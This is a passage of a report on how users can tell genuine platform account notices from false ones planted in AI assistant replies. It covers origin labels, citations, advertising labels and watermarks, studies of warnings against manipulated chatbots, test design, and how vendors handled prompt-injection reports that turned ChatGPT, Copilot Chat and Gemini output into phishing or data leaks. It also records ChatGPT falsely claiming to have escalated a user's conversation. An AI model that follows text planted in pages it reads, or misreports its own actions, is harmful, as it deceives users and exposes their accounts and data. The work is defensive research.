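The copy in the wrong colour fooled four of the nine participants with the Agent and three with the Sigil. Two were more willing to continue with the miscoloured Agent than with their real one. Several participants forgot what their mark looked like within minutes of seeing it, and one asked for a way to display the real one for comparison.

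The loading symbol worked badly, unlike the bank's maintenance notice. But here a researcher had just explained the marks and was asking about each picture in turn. The symbol also did not move, so some people had to be told what it was.

The Logo, by contrast, was always in view, at the user's feet or overhead, and moved to eye level when the browser prompted the user. A website that drew its own copy would therefore put two logos in the scene. Participants rated their likelihood of continuing at 4.33 with the real Logo alone, and at 1.22 or 1.56 with a second one present, depending on where it was. The Logo was the least popular of the three, but Hosfelt and colleagues recommended it.

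Nine people rating pictures can't show how well any of these would work in daily use. The idea behind the Logo is still valuable because it makes a fake show up as something extra, whereas a secret mark requires the user to notice that something is missing or slightly wrong.

Another weakness of secret marks in an assistant is that the model may learn them. Hosfelt and colleagues require that a recording of the scene not capture the secret. A user who uploads a screenshot of a genuine notice, or lets an agent view the screen, would give the model a picture of the mark. An attacker could then use planted text to ask the model to describe or redraw the mark.

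### Reserved areas and colours

The simplest design for an assistant puts all genuine account notices in one part of the platform's interface and never shows the model's output there. This is not enough on its own, because a user alarmed by a warning in the reply has no particular reason to check that area and see that it is empty.

The Logo suggests that the platform could keep a small account status permanently in view, reading "Account notices: none" or "Account notices: 1". In the running example, the reply would report a strange sign-in while the status showed no notices, so the user would see a contradiction instead of having to notice that a real notice was missing. A similar status could have helped Allan Brooks. ChatGPT falsely told him that it had escalated his conversation, and a line in the menu showing that he had filed no reports would have contradicted that claim.

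This design should be tested before anyone adopts it, because a false warning can include an excuse for the contradiction, such as a claim that the status takes an hour to update. The status also has to stay visible on a phone, where products tend to hide menus to save space. It should show only the number of notices, since a line such as "Your account is secure" would repeat the mistake of the lock.

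Colour and typeface are weak labels by themselves. Participants in Jackson's study paid no measurable attention to window frames of the wrong colour, and a generated page can use any colour. A reserved colour can still help people find the area for notices once they know about it. It does not help blind users, a limitation Hosfelt and colleagues acknowledge in their own visual marks. A screen reader can announce "account notice" before a genuine message, but it will also read those words aloud if the model writes them. Users therefore need a command or menu item that takes them to the platform's list of notices. Spoken conversations have no separate area for notices, so the safest rule is for the assistant to send the user to that list for anything about the account.

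### A warning attached to the reply

Following the advice of Thompson and colleagues, a product could also add an active warning to suspicious replies. When a filter detects a claim about the user's account, the platform would add a line beneath the reply: "The assistant wrote this. It cannot see sign-ins to your account." A button next to the line would open the real list of notices. If the assistant can see sign-ins, the line needs different wording, because a false statement from the platform would make users trust its real notices less.

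Adding this line is a better use for an imperfect filter than blocking replies. If the filter flags an honest summary of a real security email, the line is still true and only takes up a little space. With the invented numbers used earlier for a filter on all replies, about one reply in 99 would carry the line. Someone who reads 20 replies a day would see it roughly every five days, which is probably rare enough for it to keep some meaning.

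The filter also misses some false notices, and users who are used to seeing the line may trust notices without it more, just as readers of the Internet Explorer help file trusted pages that set off no warning. The platform should therefore never claim to mark every false notice. It can more reliably tell users that genuine notices appear only in the list.

Research partly shows how people react when they are told plainly where a text came from. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Some read answers presented as the work of AI, and others read the same text presented as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the text less and were less willing to share it when they thought AI had written it.

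That is encouraging for labels, but the difference in trust was the only main result whose significance changed under a further statistical check. Participants were also told directly where the text came from, while users have to notice a small label first. Li and Aral also tested an explanation of how AI search works, which had no effect on trust on average, so a short statement about the particular reply is probably a better use of the space than a paragraph about language models.

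### Labels on text from the web

In the running example, the label "Written by AI" is true but incomplete, because the warning came from whoever wrote the page. A label naming the page would be more informative, but it is difficult to produce because a model blends its sources. The product can record which pages it gave to the model, but not which page each sentence of the reply came from. Asking the model would mean relying on the component that the attacker has manipulated.

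To quote a web page, the model can give the position of the passage, and the product's code can copy the words from the page and display them in a box with the page's domain. The model can't alter a quotation made this way or attribute it to another site. The words may still be an attacker's, but they appear under the attacker's own domain, which makes them look much less like a message from the platform.

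This treatment doesn't work for paraphrase, which makes up most of a summary. The product can cover paraphrase with a broader statement that is always correct: "This reply draws on text from example.com." It should take the domain from its own record and keep the line for the rest of the conversation, as it does the restrictions of untrusted mode. The user then knows that an outsider had a chance to influence the reply, though not which sentence was planted.

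Users would notice this label less if they saw it often, so developers could keep it small for ordinary searches and make it more prominent when the material comes from a place where strangers can write to the user, such as an inbox or a public comment section. Developers could also use the same record to make links from a summarised page look different from the assistant's own, as Ahmeti proposed after the ChatGPT demonstration.

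### Citations that make a reply more convincing

A citation looks like an origin label, but readers also take it as a reason to believe the sentence. Li and Aral measured how strong this second effect is by giving some participants AI answers with reference links and others the same answers without them. Within the group that saw links, they randomly made the references correct or invalid, for example broken or invented.

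The links raised trust and willingness to share equally, whether or not they were valid. Participants who were given links clicked more and spent more time on each answer, but they did not trust the invalid references less than the valid ones. The links had a larger effect on people without a college degree.

Links significantly increased trust for three of the nine questions: those on inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs that AI might replace. They had no significant effect for others, such as those on vaccine schedules or gun control. All nine questions were about public affairs and none of the answers concerned the reader's own account, so the experiment doesn't show how much a citation would increase trust in a false security warning. But it gives no reason to expect that readers will notice a bad citation on their own.

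An attacker can exploit citations in two ways. The model can cite a respectable source it never used, such as the platform's own help centre. Or the product can cite a real source but omit the one that matters, as Slack AI did with the attacker's channel.

Developers can prevent invented citations by building citations from the product's own record. The product gives each retrieved document an identifier, the model refers to that identifier, and the renderer displays a citation only if the identifier is in the record for that reply. A link that the model writes in Markdown should never be styled like a citation, even if its text is a small number in brackets.

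This shows that the assistant retrieved the document, not that the document supports the sentence. A second model could compare the two, but it would make mistakes, and planted text in the document might mislead it too. A simpler fix for the omission in the Slack AI case is to list every document the model read for the answer, including those it did not cite. The list will sometimes be long, but it would have shown the Slack user a public channel they had never joined.

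### "Sponsored" labels

Advertising in an assistant adds another speaker. An advertiser has paid for the message, the platform has placed it, and the model may have written the text around it. The label "Sponsored" means only that the advertiser paid, but an advertisement in the platform's own typeface can easily give the impression that the platform has checked the advertiser's claims.

An advertising label is dependable only if the product's code inserts the advertisement as a separate block, because the code can then label exactly what it inserted. If the model works a paid recommendation into its answer, no record of inserted text shows which sentences count as advertising, so the product has to determine that another way.

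Even when a platform applies a label reliably, users can infer little about replies that lack it. When an assistant follows one of the promotional instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web, its recommendation carries no "Sponsored" label because nobody paid the platform. Users who have learned that paid content is always labelled may take the recommendation for the assistant's honest opinion.

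Advertising can also make false notices more believable. If users regularly see advertisements in boxes with headings and buttons among the replies, a false notice that looks similar will not stand out. The platform can keep advertisements outside the reply area, show the advertiser's name and domain, and refuse any that resemble an account warning or use the platform's name. It should also use different interface components for advertisements and genuine notices.

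The browser studies give little reason to expect people to notice a small grey label above a block of text. The platform also earns money when people click on advertisements, so it has a motive to keep the label discreet. An independent test of whether users can pick out the advertisements is therefore better evidence than a company's statement that the label is clear.

### Content credentials and watermarks

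Origin labels are easy to confuse with content credentials and watermarks, two technologies that identify AI-made media. Content credentials follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). They attach to a file a signed record of which camera or program produced it and what later programs changed. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself that suitable software can detect, such as slight changes to an image's pixels or to a model's choice of words.

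Both describe how content was made, which is also the main concern of laws on labelling AI-made media. A user facing an account warning needs to know who is making the claim, and knowing how the warning was made can suggest the wrong answer.

| What appears on the screen | What a credential or watermark can show | What an origin label should say |
|---|---|---|
| The false account warning, in text | AI wrote it, as with every other reply | The assistant wrote this using text from an outside page |
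| A genuine notice with an AI-made illustration | AI made the picture | The platform sent this notice |
| A photograph of a real warning, planted in a web page and shown in a reply | A camera took the picture | This picture comes from an outside page |
| A malicious guide that a stranger published on the assistant's site | The assistant wrote the text | A user published this page |

The photograph is the most awkward case because its credential could be completely accurate, and a user who saw that a real camera had taken the picture might trust the warning more. The published guide has a similar gap, because a record that the company's own model wrote the text contains no information about the stranger who asked for it.

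Credentials and watermarks can also disappear. A screenshot creates a new file without the original's signed record, and heavy editing or paraphrase can weaken a watermark, so their absence doesn't show that a person made the content.

Credentials are still useful for tracing images that leave an assistant. A company can check whether its own model produced a fake sign-in screen circulating elsewhere. If the product displays credentials inside a conversation, it should attach them to the individual image and word them narrowly, for example "Edited with AI, according to the file's record". A "Verified" badge in the corner of a picture would give attackers one more mark of approval to put on a false notice.

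## Testing whether users can tell the difference

No published study appears to have tested whether people can tell false platform notices from genuine ones in an AI assistant. The closest experiments tested whether people notice that an assistant is working against them, and whether warnings help.

### Three warnings for compromised assistants

In *Are You Sure?* (2026), Li, Dai and colleagues had 303 people work with assistants that the researchers had secretly manipulated. Each person did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, answering email or comparing travel options. In the hiring task, invisible text in a CV exaggerated one candidate's qualifications. In the travel task, the assistant added $10 to a competitor's fare. The instructions described only the tasks.

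Each participant saw one of three warnings: a disclaimer shown once at the start, a small icon and reminder beside every reply, or an alert that appeared when the assistant produced suspicious output and that participants had to acknowledge before continuing. The researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing.

| Warning | Noticed something, all participants | IT professionals | Everyone else |
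|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder with every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

The paper's tables add up only if these figures are shares of tasks (47 of 549, 36 of 180 and 45 of 180), not shares of participants as the paper describes them. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something in at least one task.

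The group sizes are a bigger problem. The paper's method section describes random assignment to groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but its tables list groups of 183, 60 and 60, and the percentages fit only the sizes in the tables. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the researchers tested some people later or moved them between groups, the groups may have differed in more than the warning they saw.

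If the tables are accurate, the reminder and the alert both outperformed the disclaimer by more than chance would easily explain. The gap between 20% and 25% could be due to chance. Only 24% of the people given the disclaimer remembered seeing it, which probably explains much of its poor result.

Some people who saw the alert may have answered "yes" because the alert itself was unusual. A stricter measure counted a "yes" only if the person could also describe what had gone wrong. People met this standard in 2.7% of tasks with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the alert, so the alert helped some people identify the problem.

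How much the alert helped depended on the task. The share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert in the cover-letter task, and from 9.8% to 50% in the web-search task. For travel and email it rose only to 15%. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a letter takes less work to check than an itinerary or an email. Each of the alert figures seems to come from about 20 people, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, a warning would help more by making checking easy, for example with a button that opens the platform's real list of account notices.

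Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how often people would have suspected an honest assistant. The alert was also never a false alarm, whereas a filter in a product has to detect when a warning is needed and will sometimes interrupt users unnecessarily.

None of the nine tasks involved an imitated platform notice. Participants had to check the assistant's work to catch the inflated fare, but a user has to question who wrote an account warning to catch a false one, which could be easier or harder. The 8.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how many users would recognize the warning in the running example as false.

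### Experts and trust

Li and colleagues emphasize the IT professionals' lower scores, which they call the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that experts judge the quality of an assistant's output and assume that it worked honestly. In one programming task, the assistant recommended a malicious software package. None of the professionals given the disclaimer noticed anything odd, compared with 8.1% of other users.

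The evidence for a general paradox is limited. Across all three warnings, the professionals noticed something in 12.3% of tasks and everyone else in 15.2%, a gap that chance would produce about one time in five. The safer conclusion is that technical expertise gave no visible protection. A company that tests its notices on its own engineers shouldn't assume that ordinary users will do worse, or that the engineers will do well.

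Confidence didn't predict who noticed an attack either. Those who did had started out about as confident in their ability to spot problems as those who didn't (3.98 and 4.03 out of 5). The people who noticed had trusted AI slightly less at the start, and more of them had seen it go wrong before. It's unclear whether they also checked AI output significantly more often, because the paper gives a *p*-value of 0.045 in the text and 0.054 in the table, on either side of the usual 0.05 cut-off.

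Among people who missed the attack, those who had seen the reminder or the alert often reported a larger rise in trust than those who had seen only the disclaimer. Some said the warnings made the system seem well protected. One IT professional said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety".

The researchers measured trust with one question about AI systems in general, and every group saw some kind of warning, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) offers weak support from a survey of 52 people, some of whom took an AI disclaimer as a sign of honesty. The survey is more useful as a caution against relying on people's own reports of how much a disclaimer influenced them. They rated its influence 3.26 out of 5 when it was a banner at the top of the text, and 3.12 when there was no disclaimer.

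### Advice that people doubted and followed

A much smaller experiment recorded what people did as well as what they thought. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) told 15 people they were trying out a new security chatbot for a company's home workers. They used it to set up a Windows computer in five steps: password, firewall, antivirus software, encryption and screen lock. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three steps. For the last two, the researchers switched it to a version trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

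Nobody reported suspecting the switch. The paper says that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, which would make at least 20 tasks, but it also says that people completed 16 of 30 tasks using bad advice. Because these counts conflict and the researchers lost some activity logs, the study supports only the rough conclusion that people followed bad advice about half the time or more.

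Participants often followed the chatbot's instructions despite doubting them. One followed the firewall instructions while having "little confidence in their correctness". Another disliked AI and said a chatbot could not be trusted to help an average person secure a computer, but opened the firewall ports anyway. Researchers relying on a questionnaire would have concluded that the chatbot had failed to deceive either participant.

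The participants had reasons to comply that a user at home might not have. In the scenario, their employer had told them to use the chatbot, a researcher was watching, and they couldn't check anything online. But an employee who gets a false notice from a workplace assistant may well feel similar pressure.

What people already knew affected whether they distrusted bad advice. Five of the six people told to disable or greatly delay the screen lock distrusted the advice, because they could see why an unlocked computer was risky. Only two of six distrusted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, which sounds like extra protection. A false account warning is probably more like the antivirus advice, since securing an account after a strange sign-in is sensible and the user has no reason to object.

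Lit and colleagues found that people trusted the chatbot more when its directions through the Windows menus were correct, even if the advice was bad. A test of false notices should therefore include one that describes the product's menus accurately, because a test with only clumsy notices will overestimate how well users can spot false ones.

### Warnings above the chat and beneath the reply

Many assistants display a permanent line of small print about AI. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested banners of this kind in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. The 2,610 participants discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side, and the banner stayed above the chat throughout.

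A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no measurable effect. A more specific banner, which said that the chatbot might agree with people even when they were wrong, slightly lowered users' trust in it, but they remained just as convinced that they were in the right and no more willing to make amends. The result may not carry over to false security warnings, which work differently from flattery, but it gives little reason to expect much from a permanent "Written by AI" label. It also shows that a warning can lower people's trust in a chatbot without making the chatbot less persuasive.

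Warnings attached to particular replies did better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a hidden harmful aim, such as steering someone towards risky investments. For about half of them, a notice interrupted the chat after the third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag beneath each manipulative reply named the kind of pressure it used. Clicking the reply highlighted the manipulative phrase and explained the chatbot's likely motive.

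On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the warnings moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for people with the warnings. Among people with the warnings, intention to act on the advice also fell, but by less than their opinion of the chatbot's motives did.

The warnings were so accurate because they displayed the tactic the chatbot had been instructed to choose before writing each reply. A real attacker provides no such record. Smith and colleagues also tried using a separate model to identify the tactics from the text alone, but it agreed with human judges barely more than would be expected by chance. The judges agreed only moderately with one another. The experiment therefore shows what nearly perfect warnings could achieve, which is much more than any current filter could.

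The study also had no honest chatbot for comparison. People who were told that a chatbot could be manipulative might have resisted good advice just as firmly.

The line suggested earlier tells users that the assistant cannot see sign-ins to their account. It avoids part of the detection problem because the software only has to recognise that a reply mentions a sign-in.

Where the warnings appear also matters. In early interviews with 12 people, Smith and colleagues tried a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic found so far. People rarely used the panel and found it overwhelming, but they did read the tags beneath the replies. This is some evidence against relying on a permanent account status in the menu, although one short line is much easier to take in than a long list. A developer could test the status alone, the line beneath the reply alone, and both together.

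### Why the test needs genuine notices

If a new warning leads users to reject 90% of false notices and 90% of genuine ones, they are not telling the two apart. Rejecting genuine notices also does harm, because a user who dismisses a real report of a stranger's sign-in leaves the stranger in the account.

Many studies of deception can't show whether people can tell genuine messages from fake ones. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), for example, had working adults rate simulated phishing messages but no legitimate ones, a limitation it acknowledges. Account notices are especially hard to judge because genuine ones have many of the features that people learn to associate with fraud, such as urgency and a request to click. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), each additional phishing-like feature in a legitimate email lowered the odds of a correct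 judgment by about 32%.

An intervention can also make people more suspicious without making them better at telling real messages from fake ones. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing research, describes a 2022 experiment in which rewards for reporting phishing increased both correct reports and false alarms, while punishments reduced both.

Signal detection theory separates these two effects. It assumes that each notice gives the user some impression of how suspicious it is, and that the user rejects notices above a personal threshold. False notices seem more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations:

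d′ = *z*(share of false notices rejected) − *z*(share of genuine notices rejected)

The function *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If users reject 70% of false notices and 40% of genuine ones, d′ is *z*(70%) − *z*(40%) = 0.524 − (−0.253), or about 0.78. A d′ of zero means that users cannot tell the two apart. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age* uses d′ to score how well people distinguish phishing emails from safe ones.

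The table applies the formula to some invented results.

| Result | False notices rejected | Genuine notices rejected | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 70% | 40% | 0.78 |
| Users become more suspicious of everything | 90% | 69% | 0.79 |
| Users become more trusting of everything | 50% | 22% | 0.77 |
| Users catch more false notices and reject no more genuine ones | 90% | 40% | 1.53 |
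| Users judge both kinds well | 90% | 10% | 2.56 |

In the second row, the warning raised the rejection of false notices by 20 percentage points but did not improve users' ability to tell false notices from real ones. The warning would have looked like a success in a study that tested only false notices.

Developers still need both percentages as well as d′, because d′ doesn't reflect how common false notices are or how much harm each mistake does. As with filters, false alarms add up when false notices are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 notices were false, users at the starting point would reject seven false notices and 396 genuine ones.

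### Matched notices

The genuine and false notices should differ only in who sent them. Otherwise, participants can tell them apart by an irrelevant difference. *PiMRef* (2025) used real account-security emails as its legitimate messages, but its phishing emails were all invitations from conferences and journals, so participants could have sorted the two by topic. *Email fraud* avoided this problem where possible by choosing phishing and legitimate emails from the same types of company, with similar requests such as resetting a password.

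In a test of an AI assistant, the genuine and false notices could both report a sign-in from the same device and city, in the same tone and at the same length. The genuine notice would appear where the product normally puts account notices, with its usual label. The false one would appear at the end of the assistant's otherwise accurate summary. Position and label have to differ because the test is meant to show whether users can use them to tell the notices apart.

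The wording of a typical genuine notice is well documented. Markert, Lassak and colleagues analysed 72 sign-in emails from real services for *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), then built a representative email from the features found in at least half of them. Most of the 72 gave the time, country and browser, and nearly all explained what to do if the user didn't recognise the sign-in.

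The false notices should include one with a phone number instead of a link, and one with an excuse for the missing label or empty account status. Researchers can insert prepared replies instead of planting instructions for the model to follow, so that every participant sees the same words and nobody has to build a working attack.

### A task that isn't about security

People look harder for fraud when they know a study is about fraud. Markert and colleagues avoided this by presenting their study to 229 people as a psychological test that required an account. Some participants got a login notice after signing in themselves. Others got one about a week later, when they hadn't signed in, and had two days to respond before the final stage. Only 22% of the people who should have changed their password did so.

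Researchers could test an assistant by recruiting people to try out its summaries. Participants would create an account, use the assistant to compare several articles, and write a short recommendation, with a bonus for good work. The notice would appear partway through, when they had a reason to keep going. In the bank-picture study, customers using their own accounts were more cautious than people playing a role, so participants should have something to lose, such as the bonus earned so far, which could be held in the account.

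Each person should see only one notice, either false or genuine, because seeing one would change how they judge another. Researchers would randomly assign each person a kind of notice and a screen design, such as the current one or one with a warning line beneath the reply. A further group would see no notice, so that researchers could measure how often people open their account settings without one.

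The link in a false notice should lead to a page that the researchers control. The page can record that someone arrived and started typing, but it should discard whatever they type, since people reuse passwords.

### Behaviour first, questions afterwards

Researchers should log what participants do before asking them anything, because a question about unusual messages reveals what the study is about. Li and colleagues' sample questionnaire for the cover-letter task ends by telling participants about the manipulation and asking how serious it is. It is unclear from the paper whether participants read this before their next task. If they did, the results from later tasks came from people who had already been warned.

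A simple count of clicks is not enough either. The same action can be right for one notice and wrong for the other.

| What the participant does | After a false notice | After a genuine notice |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the instructions in the notice | Deceived | Responds correctly |
| Opens the account menu to check | Safe, and finds no such notice | Responds correctly, and finds the notice |
| Reports or dismisses it as fake | Responds correctly | Rejects a genuine notice |
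| Does nothing | Safe, perhaps by luck | Leaves the account at risk |

Tests should give users credit for choosing to check a message, whether it is genuine or fake. Kleitman, Law and Kay (2018), in *It's the deceiver and the receiver*, let 150 students keep an email, delete it or look for more information, and counted only deletion of a genuine email as a false alarm. They also found that missing phishing and rejecting genuine email were separate tendencies, so a person's score on one is a poor substitute for their score on the other.

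The last row of the table is the hardest to interpret. In the study by Markert and colleagues, most of the people who should have changed their password didn't. If researchers count everyone who did nothing as having rejected the notice, they may credit people with good judgement they didn't have. After the task, researchers can ask these people whether they saw the notice, what they thought it was and who they think sent it. Only those who saw it and disbelieved it count as rejecting it. Researchers should report the rest separately, because a genuine notice that nobody sees is also a design failure.

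Asking people how sure they are adds little to such a test. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote code with hidden defects. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

### Debriefing

A study that deceives participants needs ethics board approval and a full explanation afterwards. Participants should learn which notice they saw, that no stranger entered their account, and how to check a real notice in products they use. They should get the full bonus whatever they did. Lit and colleagues explained the deception, corrected the bad advice, and let people withdraw their data without losing any pay.

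The explanation should come soon after the session, particularly for anyone who saw a false notice about a break-in, since they may otherwise worry or change passwords elsewhere. Anyone who typed a password into the false page should hear that the researchers didn't keep it.

A debriefing may also help. More than 90% of the people who noticed an attack after Li and colleagues' reminder or alert said they would be more careful in future, but the researchers didn't follow up to see whether they were.

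A single session can't show how people treat a label they have seen many times. To test this, participants need to use the assistant normally for several weeks before the notice appears. The sample should include phone users and people who use screen readers. Li and colleagues excluded phones, and nine in ten of their participants had a degree.

### How many people to test

The number of participants depends on the difference that the test has to detect. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a reminder raises the share of people who notice a false notice from 8.6% to 20%, borrowing the rates from Li and colleagues. The usual standards are a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, in either direction, and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number needed in each group is

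*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.086, *p*₂ is 0.20 and *p̄* is their average, 0.143. The two terms in the square brackets come to 0.970 and 0.411. Their sum squared, divided by 0.114 squared, gives about 147 people per group.

Detecting smaller differences takes far more people. Telling 20% from 25%, the gap between Li and colleagues' reminder and alert, would take about 1,094 people per group, and their tables have 60.

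The formula also assumes that each person supplies one result. Three tasks from one person provide less information than one task from each of three people, because someone who is suspicious in the first task is likely to be suspicious in the others.

A test that also includes genuine notices needs still more participants. If 147 people see a false notice and 70% reject it, and another 147 see a genuine one and 40% reject it, the 95% confidence interval for d′ is roughly 0.48 to 1.07. That is enough to show that people can tell the two apart to some extent, but not enough to compare two similar designs. To show that a new label raises rejection of false notices from 70% to 80% while rejection of genuine notices stays at 40%, a developer would need about 550 people in each of four groups, or 2,200 in all. Ibrahim and colleagues tested more people than that, so a large company or a university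 team could recruit enough participants.

A small company can still test 20 people to learn whether they see the notice, what they think the label means and where they go to check. But it shouldn't base a safety claim on the result. Even if none of the 20 followed a false notice, the true rate among users could be as high as 14%.

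## Judging reports and deciding who is responsible

In 2025 and 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google each closed at least one of the reports described earlier without accepting that it showed a security vulnerability. The researchers disagreed and published their findings, usually with the company's reasons for its decision.

### How the companies replied

Permiso reported the ChatGPT attack on April 29, 2026 through Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the result because the report lacked detail. Permiso sent a fuller version on May 1, with screenshots and clearer steps. It had claimed cross-site scripting in the title of the first version, but claimed only data leakage and phishing in the title of the second. The new version was marked as not applicable, and later as a duplicate.

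Two days after Permiso published, eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) inferred from Permiso's timeline that OpenAI had not fixed the problem. It advised readers to have ChatGPT summarise only websites they trust.

Radware reported its generated phishing pages to Microsoft on January 16, 2026. Microsoft passed the findings to the product's maintainers so they could take protective action. Radware sent OpenAI a similar report on January 31, and four days later Bugcrowd told the researchers that the report was not applicable. Bugcrowd said OpenAI thought the report had not shown how the attack differed from other attacks that persuade a victim to open a malicious file. Radware replied that in this attack the victim starts the conversation, waits for the answer and gets the link from a system they already trust, but it received no further response.

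Microsoft took about three weeks to close Checkmarx's report on the Copilot Chat image leak. In its letter, Microsoft cited the unusual steps, unreliable results and warnings mentioned earlier. It also relied on a principle it calls "Workplace Trust", under which it assumes that users review and trust the code they choose to run. That assumption fits Checkmarx's demonstration poorly, because the planted text could come from an online article the assistant consulted.

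Google gave Checkmarx two different reasons for not fixing link leaks. It marked the report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)", but wrote in its letter that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug. The severity of a problem doesn't determine how hard it is to fix, so a company should give its view of each separately.

### What a closed report shows

When a company rejects a report, its reply usually doesn't show that the attack fails, though readers can easily take the rejection to mean that.

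| Reply or later finding | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Not reproducible | The company's staff did not get the result from the steps they had | Whether better instructions would have worked |
| Not applicable | The company considers the report outside its programme's rules | Whether the attack can harm users |
| Duplicate | Someone had reported the same problem before | Whether the company accepted or fixed it |
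| Won't fix | The company plans no repair | Whether it considers the problem minor or just hard to fix |
| The attack no longer works | The researchers' version failed when they tried it again | Whether the company fixed the cause or a new model happened to behave differently |

The last row applies to Radware, which inferred from its failed retests that both companies had blocked the versions it tested. Neither company has publicly announced a fix for them.

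A later vulnerability notice may also concern a different flaw. VulDB's *Microsoft Copilot Chat Downstream injection* lists a flaw from May 2026 in the Copilot Chat built into Microsoft's Edge browser, where unsafe output could let an outsider obtain information. Nothing in the entry connects this flaw to Checkmarx's report, which concerned a programming tool, but the entry does show that unsafe output from an assistant can qualify as a vulnerability.

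### Ordinary deception or the platform's own voice

A good argument supports OpenAI's answer to Radware. In a typical false-notice attack, nobody breaks into the company's systems, and the victim has to click a link, type a password or make a phone call. A criminal could send the same warning by email. Any product that displays text can display false statements, and no patch can make a model repeat only true ones. If every misleading summary counted as a vulnerability, security staff would have less time for flaws that expose data without any mistake by the user.

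Some bounty rules reflect this view. Google (2023) excluded harmful uses of its AI products that were already possible with other tools. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's newer AI programme excludes prompt injection itself but covers attacks that leak sensitive data or alter a victim's account.

The researchers' best argument is that ChatGPT does more than deliver the attacker's message. Permiso objects that users trust the reply because they trust ChatGPT. Unlike most emails, a summarised web page does not pass through a spam filter first. The attacker supplied only text, and ChatGPT's software determined how it appeared.

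Each side is right about a different part of the attack. The wording is ordinary deception, which a company can reduce but cannot promise to prevent. The live link, the image and the missing source result from the product's own code, which only the company can change.

Google has a category between a vulnerability and no problem, which its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* call an "abuse risk". An abuse risk is a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google thinks such features often shouldn't be disabled but need protections against large-scale misuse. Links in summaries fit this description well.

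One of Google's criteria also supports the researchers. SecurityWeek reports that the AI programme accepts reports of some phishing attacks in which an outsider's HTML persists on a Google-branded site and reaches other users. The attack must be convincing, and the page must lack a "user-generated content" warning. Google therefore already treats the lack of a label showing where content came from as part of the flaw. Gemini's email warning with the phone number would still fall outside this rule because it was text in one person's summary.

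### Four questions for ranking a report

Four facts settle most of the dispute about a particular report:

- whether the harm needs a click or some other action by the user
- whether private data leaves the product
- whether the product showed where the content came from
- whether a fixed rule could have stopped the attack

The answers to the first three give a level of severity.

| Level | What happens |
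|---|---|
| 1 | Private data leaves as soon as the reply appears |
| 2 | Private data leaves after the user clicks or submits something |
| 3 | No private data leaves, but the reply presents an outsider's message with no sign of its origin |
| 4 | The same as level 3, except that the product clearly shows the origin |

The top two levels follow Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems. Microsoft rates prompt injection as Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without any action by that user, and Important if the user has to click. It gives misleading content no severity rating and only decides whether it is in scope. The closest content category covers attempts to manipulate public understanding, which hardly describes a false warning to one user. False notices therefore need the lower two levels.

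"Private data" here means conversations, files, account details and anything the user types into a form that the product displayed or generated. If typed information were left out, Radware's fake checkout page would rank low because the assistant did not already have the card number. A network address alone does not count, since every website a person visits receives it.

A reviewer can lower a report's rating by one level if the attack needs an unusual setup or seldom works. Lowering it further would be risky, because attackers can improve a method and try again. The reviewer should count clicks from the moment the reply appears and treat earlier steps as part of the setup. This would have cleared up some of the disagreement over the Copilot Chat leak. Checkmarx called the leak zero-click because the user did nothing after the assistant read the planted text, while Microsoft's objection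 was about how many unusual actions the whole attack required.

The company's response should depend on both the level and whether a fixed rule would stop the attack. If a rule would stop it, the company should treat the report as a flaw and add the rule, which it can then test. If only better training, filters or labels would help, the company should send the report to the people responsible for those. When two reports have the same level, the company should first handle the one that a fixed rule would resolve, because that repair is more certain.

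### Three reports ranked

The table applies the questions to the Copilot Chat leak, Permiso's attack on ChatGPT and the phone-number warning in Gemini.

| Question | Copilot Chat image leak | False account warning in ChatGPT | Phone-number warning in Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the user have to act? | No | Yes for the link, no for the image | Yes, by making a call |
| Does private data leave? | Yes, a secret key | No, only network details | No |
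| Did the product show the origin? | No, and no picture appeared | No | No |
| Could a fixed rule stop it? | Yes, by blocking outside images | Yes for the image and the live link, no for the wording | Partly, by removing invisible text before the model reads it |
| Level | 1, lowered to 2 for the unusual steps | 3 | 3 |
| Order of repair | First | Second | Third |

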